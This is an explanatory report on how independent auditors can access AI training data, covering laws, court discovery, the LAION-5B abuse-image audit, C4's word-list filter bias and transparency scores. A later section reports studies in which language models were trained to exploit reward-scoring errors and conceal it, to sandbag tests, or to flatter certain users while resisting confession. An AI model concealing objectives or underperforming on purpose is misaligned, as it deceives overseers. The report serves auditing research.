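# Access to AI training data for independent auditors: laws, enforcement and obstacles

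## What auditors want to see and what access can mean

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. A model's training dataset consists of that text and the examples developers later use to correct and specialise the model. Developers of proprietary models usually keep the dataset secret and often say little about how they selected it. An independent auditor is a person or body outside the developer, with no stake in the result, who checks a system or claim against a standard. Auditors normally start from whatever the developer chooses to disclose. Some laws, court orders and voluntary arrangements give certain outsiders more, from a general public description to the data itself, and people call all of it "access".

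### From web page to model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish enough for others to trace a web page, such as an article on a local newspaper's site, into a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the institute's pipeline, with document counts.

First, a program called a crawler visits the page's web address and saves a copy. Olmo 3 starts from 104 snapshots of the web published by Common Crawl, a non-profit. The archive file from this stage contains the raw page, its address and the time of capture, so an auditor can learn where and when the crawler found a text. Developers also crawl privately, which leaves outsiders without a public copy to compare with. According to a court order, *Magistrate Judge Wang denies discovery of Bing Index without prejudice* (2025), Microsoft and OpenAI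 both crawled the web under a 2023 agreement and produced a "GPT Bot Dataset".

Extraction software then removes menus and page code and keeps the text. The choice of software affects quality. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), text from two dedicated extraction programs led to benchmark scores at least 2.5 points higher than Common Crawl's ready-made text did. The records from this step are the program's name, settings and output. They let an auditor see which words the model could have been trained on and which were removed, perhaps including a copyright notice in the page footer.

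Ettinger and colleagues filtered 252.6 billion web documents down to 38.8 billion. They used a blocklist of spam and adult sites, rules on length, symbols and repetition, and a classifier that keeps only English, which would remove the newspaper's article if it were in Welsh. For a separate collection of academic PDFs, they used two language models to flag documents with sensitive personal data and removed 4.9% of the files. The blocklist, thresholds and classifiers are the records to ask for, because they show whose writing the developer removed and why. Such records also help auditors check safety claims. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report of another language model, mentions a classifier that detects "policy-prohibited data". To test that claim, an auditor would need the classifier, its cut-off and some of the pages it rejected.

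Next comes deduplication. Removing exact copies took the Olmo 3 web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies took it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut passages repeated within and across pages. Developers deduplicate partly because a model tends to memorise text repeated many times in its training data. But deduplication can also make a publisher's text harder for auditors to find. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies, so the newspaper's article may remain in the dataset under the address of a site that copied it. A search by the newspaper's address would miss it, and only a record of the duplicate groups would reveal the link.

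At the mixing stage, the developer decides how much weight to give each kind of text. Web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. The developer records these decisions in a table of weights, such as the one in *Olmix* (2026), a study of mixing methods. A list of sources alone would not show that one of the study's mixes raises scientific papers from the arXiv repository from 0.33% of the available text to 3.66% of the mix, and lowers web pages on adult topics from 1.08% to 0.63%.

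Companies can also train on licensed archives, their users' conversations and synthetic text, which is written by another model. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage are labelled synthetic, including flashcards derived from Reddit and reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. For these sources, the useful records are licence contracts, proof of consent, and the name of the generating model with the instructions it received. They show whether the developer had permission and whether another company's terms of use forbade using the text for training.

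The log from pretraining, the long first training run over the data mix, should link a particular version of the dataset to a particular model. Without that link, an auditor cannot know whether the data they are shown is the data the developer used. Even Ettinger and colleagues call their released mixes reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of example conversations, ranked answers and tasks. These sets show what the developer taught the model to say or refuse. Authors suing Meta over its Llama models therefore asked for the fine-tuning data on an "Intellectual Property" safety category, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

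Some of these records may not exist when an auditor asks for them. Companies often scatter such information across separate tools or never capture it, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident log of sources, licences, filtering policies, dataset versions and approvals.

### Seven rungs of access

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation about data from access to it, and divides access into yes-or-no queries, subsets and the full dataset. Adding what courts and regulators do in practice brings the total to seven levels.

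1. Public summary. The developer publishes a general description, and nobody gains a right to see the data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for such summaries.

2. Full documentation. The auditor reads where the data came from and how the developer collected, cleaned, filtered and mixed it. The Olmo 3 report, with its published processing code, is an example.

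3. Answers to questions. The authors suing Meta asked it to admit that its datasets "included copyrighted books". Meta admitted that they held text from a published version of one or more books, but said it did not know whether the same text appeared in the copies deposited with the US Copyright Office, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order*. The wording of the question fixes the most that an outsider can learn. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a parallel outside training data: after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, three external investigators had six days and seven pre-agreed questions.

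4. Search queries run by the developer. The outsider supplies a name, a phrase or a document, and the developer reports the matches. Music publishers suing Anthropic proposed six search terms, of which Anthropic modified and ran two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Tentative Rulings and Setting Discovery Hearing* (2025). Those searches covered users' prompts and the model's outputs, but a search of training data would raise the same dispute over who chooses the terms.

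5. Random samples. The outsider reads real documents, though only some of them. The Allen Institute publishes a sample mix of about 150 billion tokens beside the full one of nearly 6 trillion, and web pages have almost the same share in both (76.9% and 76.1%). Anyone can verify this because both are public. When a developer draws a sample in private, the auditor needs some control over the draw.

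6. Full inspection. The outsider examines the whole dataset, usually on the developer's machines and under confidentiality terms. Lawyers have borrowed the procedure from disputes over software source code, as Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) explains, and have had to adapt it to the far greater size of AI data.

7. Possession of a copy. Anyone can download the Olmo 3 data, run any test on it and publish the result without asking.

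Court orders do not always fit a single level of access. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to "produce" a complete training dataset. In litigation, "produce" can mean handing over a copy or opening the data for inspection.

### Why access to the model is something else

Much of the debate about AI audits concerns the model rather than the data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access from software and security testing and adds a new category, "outside-the-box" access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system itself, including its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and fine-tune it. Grey-box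 access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access covers the information around the system: documentation, source code, internal test results and training data.

A person can have all of a model's weights without ever having seen its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. The inspector does not see the raw materials in either case. An auditor who has only the dataset cannot say how the finished system behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data.

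Researchers use membership inference, a statistical test, to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. The test gives only probabilities, even to someone who has the model's weights. *idSCD* (2026), which presents a white-box method, warns that its results are statistical evidence, not definitive proof, that a developer used a dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found weaker traces of single documents from pretraining than from later stages, possibly because the model saw them less often. The newspaper's article was used in pretraining, so it may be harder to detect.

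### Who is asking, and for what

Four kinds of outsider seek training data, and their legal positions have little in common.

Statutes give regulators the power to demand information, commonly about personal data or illegal content, while auditors hired by the developer depend on a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Hired auditors may therefore see a good deal but be unable to report it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count an evaluation as independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence.

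Researchers, here including journalists and non-profits, typically want to study bias or the reliability of published test scores. They have no obligations to the developer and usually no power to demand anything from it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists black-box access as the level typically open to them, compared with grey-box or white-box access for regulators. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) points out that regulated financial auditors have mandated access to information and that AI has no equivalent bodies.

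Litigants have a stake in the result, so they are not independent auditors, but discovery gives them a strong tool. In this stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence, and a court can compel a developer to open its files, usually under a protective order that limits who sees them. A plaintiff need not know in advance what the files contain. eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the judge in the Meta case observed that the plaintiff authors could not prove what was in the fine-tuning data because they did not have it, and asked only whether the request was worthwhile.

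How much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. Shen and colleagues matched several audit aims to the least disclosure that would serve each one. These aims include checking for personal data, copyright, representativeness and test contamination (test questions in the training data). Their reasoning extends to illegal content and safety claims.

| What to check | Least access that would serve | Remaining difficulty |
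|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Search against lists of known illegal files | New material turns up only on inspection |
| Personal data | Documentation for its general presence; a search for one named person | A model may reveal nothing about a person whose data it learned from |
| Copyright | Search for the work; licence records | Confirming a "no" takes the data itself |
| Bias | Large random sample or full inspection | Developers can offset a skewed dataset during training |
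| Test contamination | Search for the test questions | Reworded questions escape an exact search |
| Truth of safety claims | Filtering code, with samples from before and after the filter | The developer may have discarded what it removed |

### Five questions for any right of access

Laws and court orders on training data differ so much in form that a reader can tell little from their titles about the access they give. Asking the same five questions about each one makes them comparable.

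Who may look? A right that belongs to a regulator does nothing for a researcher or a newspaper.

What auditors can examine depends on both the level of access and the stage of training it covers, since a rule on pretraining data may not apply to fine-tuning data.

Casper and colleagues describe how secure rooms at the developer's offices, remote analysis and confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets while still allowing a meaningful audit. However, Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of decision-making algorithms and found that using synthetic data in place of real records tended to hide disparities between groups.

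Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally accept a small penalty for withholding information if full disclosure would expose it to larger claims under copyright or privacy law.

Shen and colleagues split the question of whether a developer's disclosure is complete into two tests. The first is whether the developer trained on the data it disclosed. An auditor with access to the model can partly check this by comparing the probability the model assigns to that data with the probability it assigns to similar data from elsewhere. The second is whether the developer trained on anything it did not disclose. This is much harder to check because the auditor has to know what to test for.

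## What outsiders found in two open datasets, and what closed developers withhold

Outsiders have found serious faults in training datasets that anyone could download. A researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an index of web images. Researchers also found that the offensive-language filter used to build C4, a collection of web text, had removed text in African American English far more often than most other text. Developers of closed models also collect text and images from the web, but outsiders cannot run the same checks on their data.

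### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl's web archive. The dataset has more than 5.85 billion entries and, according to LAION, contains only links to images. Each entry holds an image's web address, caption and dimensions, along with an automatic estimate of whether the image is unsafe to view at work. Anyone training a model on the dataset has to download the images from those addresses. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

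Some users had reported seeing inappropriate images, but nobody had measured the problem. The law made it hard to study. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people may not search for child abuse images and must report any they come across. Thiel's audit, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), combined several methods that left the examination of images to software and to organisations permitted to see them. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

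Thiel began in September 2023, after an outside party told him of suspicious entries. He submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, computes a fingerprint from its visual content and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. None matched. Thiel then tried entries whose captions or automatic ratings made them more suspect, and some of these matched. He passed the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff looked at the images, removed false matches and noted cases where they could not judge a person's age.

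Thiel used the confirmed images to find more. For each image, he had a list of numbers that encodes what the image depicts, and images with similar content have similar numbers. He searched for the nearest neighbours of the confirmed images, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, and ran those through PhotoDNA too. This step depended on the Canadian centre's checks, because any unrelated image wrongly included among the confirmed ones would have led the search to more unrelated images.

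PhotoDNA recognises only images already catalogued. To look for uncatalogued ones, Thiel ran unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring addresses to the Canadian centre. He also obtained a list of cryptographic hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and compared it with hashes in the dataset's metadata. A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file, so the comparison fails if a single pixel has changed, but it works even when the image is no longer online.

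The technology news site 404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. He had checked more than 32 million entries, and his report called the confirmed number "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). One reason is that about 30% of the web addresses he checked no longer worked. Developers may have downloaded and trained on those images while they were still online. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

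### What a random sample would have shown

If LAION had kept its dataset private and offered auditors a random sample, the sample would have needed about 5.4 million entries for a 95% chance of including at least one illegal entry. This assumes that 3,226 of the 5.85 billion entries are illegal, so a single draw hits one with probability p = 3,226 / 5,850,000,000, or about one in 1.8 million, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If only the 1,008 confirmed items are counted, the sample would have needed about 17.4 million entries.

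| Entries drawn at random | Chance of at least one of the 3,226 suspected items | Chance of at least one of the 1,008 confirmed items |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 million | 42% | 16% |
| 5.4 million | 95% | 61% |
| 17.4 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises any illegal image in the sample. Even after finding one, the auditor would know very little about how many more there are.

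Thiel's search was far more efficient because he could choose which entries to check. He found roughly one suspected item for every 10,000 entries he examined, about 180 times the rate that random draws would give. He needed to narrow the search because PhotoDNA accepts five queries a second by default, and checking all 5.85 billion entries at that speed would take about 37 years.

Very large samples can make up for some of this. The Allen Institute's public sample of the Olmo 3 data holds about one fortieth of the full mix, and the same fraction of LAION-5B would contain about 80 of the suspected items. But if a developer gives auditors only a few thousand documents, even an honestly drawn sample will almost certainly contain nothing illegal. Auditors therefore need a right to search the whole dataset for rare and serious faults. Samples work much better for measuring common properties,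 such as the share of text in each language.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. In its account of the revision, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from the press one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first, so that it can act before the findings become public.

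Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that if only the illegal links were deleted, anyone could compare the old index with the new one and get a list of addresses for child abuse images. LAION avoided this by also deleting tens of millions of harmless entries. It published two versions of the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. For one version, it removed entries with an unsafe score above 0.95 if keyword filters also flagged them, about 65 million in all. For the stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45, which removed about 176 million.

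To find the illegal links, LAION obtained about 16 million hashes of known material from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of the LAION-5B images that it had computed in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping images at the listed addresses. This let it identify links without opening them. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as confirmed.

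LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound, because many are probably dead, and says it refutes claims of many thousands. However, the count covers only material that the partner organisations already knew about, and exact hashes miss resized or re-saved copies. It therefore does not rule out Thiel's higher estimate, which included previously uncatalogued images.

### What a word list removed from C4

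C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) became a test of whether outsiders could find faults in what a developer had removed from a dataset, as well as faults in what it contained, such as illegal images. Its developers built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used it to train T5, an early large language model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the dataset.

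C4's filters delete lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in punctuation. They also drop documents that have fewer than five sentences or that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English. Another filter removes every document containing a word on a public list of "bad" words, which was made to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. This filter ignores context, so it removes medical articles as well as pornographic stories if they contain a listed word.

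Dodge and colleagues isolated the effect of the word list by producing a version of C4 with every filter except that one. This version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in C4. Filtering with the word list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were much longer than average, probably because a long text has more chances to contain a listed word.

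The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

To study dialect, they used an existing statistical model that assigns a text to one of four varieties of English. Researchers had trained it on 60 million tweets and US census data.

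| Variety of English | Share of documents removed by the word list | Share of the documents in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

A model trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of longer web pages, and dialect is only a rough guide to who wrote a text. Still, classification errors alone can't easily explain differences this large.

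Dodge and colleagues used 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion to calculate how strongly mentioning an identity was associated with a document's removal. They did not publish the share of such documents removed. Mentions of sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association. In a random sample of 50 removed documents, the researchers judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, and the percentages imply that most of the removed documents with these words were sexual or offensive.

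An auditor with only the finished dataset would have seen that African American English made up 0.07% of it, but could not have known whether the web contained so little African American English or a filter had removed it. An auditor with only the filter's word list could have guessed which groups the filter would affect, but not how much. The researchers needed the text from before and after filtering to calculate the removal rates.

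If the word-list filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and those left made up 0.07% of the remaining dataset, their share before the filter was about 0.11%. Most of the scarcity must therefore have come from earlier steps, such as the language detector, or from the original choice of web pages. Dodge and colleagues also published a nearly raw version of the snapshot, so others can check those steps. Google had released the scripts for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars.

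Access to the text also let the researchers check for test contamination. They searched C4 for the reference answers from several published tests of text generation and found 2% to 25% of them word for word, depending on the test. A model trained on C4 could repeat those answers without having learned the task.

### How OpenAI found a bias in its own filters

OpenAI found a similar side effect when it built the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images and used them to remove about 5% of its several hundred million captioned images. OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all harmful images, accepting many false alarms, because it could train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what it had already learned. Most of the removed images broke none of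 the company's content rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent.

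The company suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same explanations.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. An image with an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered dataset, and a 20% chance of being from the filtered one, got a weight of 80 divided by 20, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values.

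Someone who could only use the finished model might have noticed that it produced too many male executives, but could not have said how much of the imbalance came from the web and how much from the filter. OpenAI could separate the two because it had the data from before and after filtering, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's count because the company did not publish the dataset.

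### Five obstacles at closed developers

Outsiders who want to examine a closed developer's data face five kinds of obstacle: silence, vague categories, missing filter rules, lost records and withdrawn datasets. A single developer can create several of these at once, and each needs a different remedy.

More AI companies withheld details of their training data as they began to compete. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not explain how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Later that year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said that such companies were becoming less transparent and gave OpenAI as an example (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

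Bommasani and others have since measured how much companies disclose. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models of mid-2025. Twelve questions concern how the company acquired its data, such as its five largest licensed sources and what it paid for them. Another five concern the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could recreate it from the company's description.

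| Company and model | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
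| Midjourney, V7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, but disclosed little more about their data than companies that keep their weights secret. AI21 Labs explained almost fully where its data came from, but revealed nothing about the data's size or composition. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. Dodge and colleagues checked C4 for this kind of overlap.

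The average score over all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions and made others stricter, which probably explains part of the fall. The index measures only what companies disclose, so a company can earn a point for naming its sources even if nobody has checked that the list is true or complete.

Developers can answer a question with vague categories that give auditors little to check. In a public summary of the kind that EU law requires, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the crawlers it used for Claude Opus 5 may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". OpenAI's disclosure under Californian law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. These descriptions fit almost any large language model. Photographers and newspapers cannot use them to find out whether their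 work is in the dataset, and auditors cannot show that the descriptions are false.

Developers that mention their filters often omit the rules. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic writes that it used several methods to clean and filter the training data, "including deduplication and classification". That sentence omits what the classifiers looked for, where the company set the thresholds and how much they removed. Even a more specific claim, like the one in the JoyAI-LLM Flash report, means little without the share of harmful items that the classifier missed and the share of harmless items that it removed by mistake.

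LAION's experience shows why a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence that the data is clean. LAION had filtered its dataset for illegal images before releasing it, but missed some. Because LAION had described its method in public, Thiel could explain to Hendrix what had gone wrong. LAION had relied partly on keywords such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model has hardly learned and a word that people who post abuse images avoid. LAION could have removed every abuse image then known if it had checked each image against existing lists.

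Some records no longer exist. A developer that trained on LAION-5B in 2022 and did not keep the images cannot download them all again, because many of the links no longer work. The tamper-evident log that Ojewale and colleagues propose would help with future models but cannot restore lost records. Outsiders also have difficulty telling a developer that has lost its records from one that does not want to show them. On some questions, Wan and colleagues give a company credit if it says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it. An auditor could ask for the same statement, which the supplier may be able to confirm.

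Outsiders can lose access to a dataset they have begun to study if its publisher withdraws it. LAION had good reason to take LAION-5B down, since anyone who had downloaded all its images almost certainly held illegal material. But the withdrawal makes it harder for other researchers to repeat Thiel's audit or to study how the images affected Stable Diffusion. Thiel told Hendrix that some people still need to do that work. He added that websites still hosted models trained on the dataset, and that most of the harm comes from the models. A law could require a developer to deposit hashes and metadata with a regulator before deleting a dataset. LAION's cleaning showed that hashes alone can identify known abuse images.

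### Missing reasons and the cost of openness

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of a dataset's contents may not tell outsiders what they need to know. He argues that accountability depends on knowing why a developer included some data and left out the rest, since those reasons determine whose interests the dataset serves. His example is web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Studies of crawlers have found that such choices can favour older English-language pages from institutions with many incoming links.

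Orr also criticises how developers write documentation. They build datasets through trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy series of steps. Readers do not learn which alternatives the developers considered, so they have little basis for objecting to the developers' choices.

Auditors who want to judge a developer's choices need both the data and the developer's reasons. A list of C4's websites would not have revealed that a filter had removed text in certain dialects, or that C4's makers had borrowed the filter's word list from a search engine project. Thiel's audit required access to the data but not the developer's reasons, because child abuse images are illegal whatever the developer was thinking when it collected them. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI explained why it preferred to remove too many images rather than too few, but nobody outside the company can check whether the filters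 worked as it described.

Another objection, from the developer's side, is that publishing training data gives critics, regulators and potential plaintiffs evidence to use against the developer, while a rival that keeps its data private can hide the same faults. LAION had to withdraw its main dataset and spend eight months repairing it. Thiel suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, but no outsider has been able to examine their training data as he examined LAION-5B. Whitmer and Rashkovich write in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that the public knows about the abuse images only because outside researchers could look inside the dataset.

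Ongoing copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about their data, according to Wan and colleagues, who note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit.

The objection is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against a legal duty that binds every developer, because secretive companies would then face the same scrutiny as open ones. Confidential inspection would also spare developers from publishing everything they hold. Fear of lawsuits does not explain all of the secrecy. IBM scored 100% in both data categories of the index. It sells mainly to businesses, which take on some of the legal risk of the models they use, and in its advertising it contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data".

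## Whether auditors need the training data: experiments and arguments

Outsiders found the faults in LAION-5B and C4 because they could examine the data. A developer could reply that auditors should test the finished model instead, since people use the model and never see the dataset. Researchers have run several experiments on what auditors gain from deeper access, but most of these vary access to the model, not to the training data.

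### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The team taught the model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots, then trained it to conceal this.

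*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. Those three teams had the model's weights and its training data. They searched the data, examined the model's internal computations and tried unusual prompts, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies. Goyal and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that access matters.

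But the game cannot show whether the data mattered, because the winning teams had both the weights and the data and might have succeeded with the weights alone. Only one team worked without either, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. A better test would add teams with only the data and teams with only the weights, and have several teams in each group.

Such a test is hard to run with people, because nobody can repeat it once they know the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where auditors tried to spot models that deliberately underperform in tests. The study had ten models and one team of auditors, which was too few to estimate detection rates. The researchers think these games are valuable because they expose how auditing methods fail.

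Anthropic later had AI agents replay the 2025 game, since an agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (software that examines a model's internals) found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, were "key to winning". This is the most direct evidence that searching the data helps, though the agents also had tools that require access to the model's weights.

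The game probably overstates how useful it is to search the training data. Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on synthetic documents describing the scoring errors, so the dataset contained much of what the auditors were looking for. Developers rarely write such documents about faults they create by accident.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test in which the investigator could not search the training data. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tested an AI investigator with 13 sets of tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many text fragments for the target to continue, and needed no access to the weights. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse.

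Some of these prompts revealed something about the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator made that model write users' messages, the users in them said they worked at Anthropic, as did the users in its training data. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

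This worked poorly on the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Half of the 6,000 conversations used to teach each behaviour showed it openly, so an auditor who read ten at random would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one example. Real fine-tuning data would seldom show a behaviour so openly, but for faults taught by example, reading the data could be much easier than questioning the model.

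### What queries can replace

Goyal and colleagues measured how three resources affect an audit: "data", computing power and access to the model's internals. By "data" they mean the auditor's queries to the model and the model's responses, not the training dataset. By computing power they mean the size of the auditor's "probe", a small neural network that turns this evidence into a verdict. They trained probes with many combinations of the three resources and compared the results. If two combinations worked equally well, an auditor could use more of one resource to make up for having less of another.

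They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, the auditor tried to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, the auditor tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The researchers measured success on the second and third tasks by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen dishonest case above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

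| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a large enough probe | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting substituted responses | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | The first internal layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less |

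In lie detection, extra transcripts could partly make up for a lack of internal access. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the average AUC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. For one of the four language models, extra transcripts fully made up for the missing access. For substituted responses, no number of queries helped an auditor who saw only the model's final predictions. The lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lie, where their average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had been trained on.

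The study did not test access to training data, which Goyal and colleagues suggest as a further resource for later work, but their explanation of the results helps predict where such access would matter. Auditors can detect a fairness gap from enough outputs because it is a property of those outputs, but the final prediction does not reveal a substituted response, which is chosen to look plausible. Neither a model's outputs nor its internals show whether a photographer agreed to the use of a picture, so auditors cannot make up for missing records with more queries.

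### Inferring what was in the dataset

Auditors without the data can still try membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that some models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services were vulnerable to it, even when the tester could only query them.

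One of the most powerful methods compares the model with many others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied it as follows:

1. Take a large pool of documents and draw many random halves from it.
2. Train a "reference" model on each half. About half of these models will have seen any given document.
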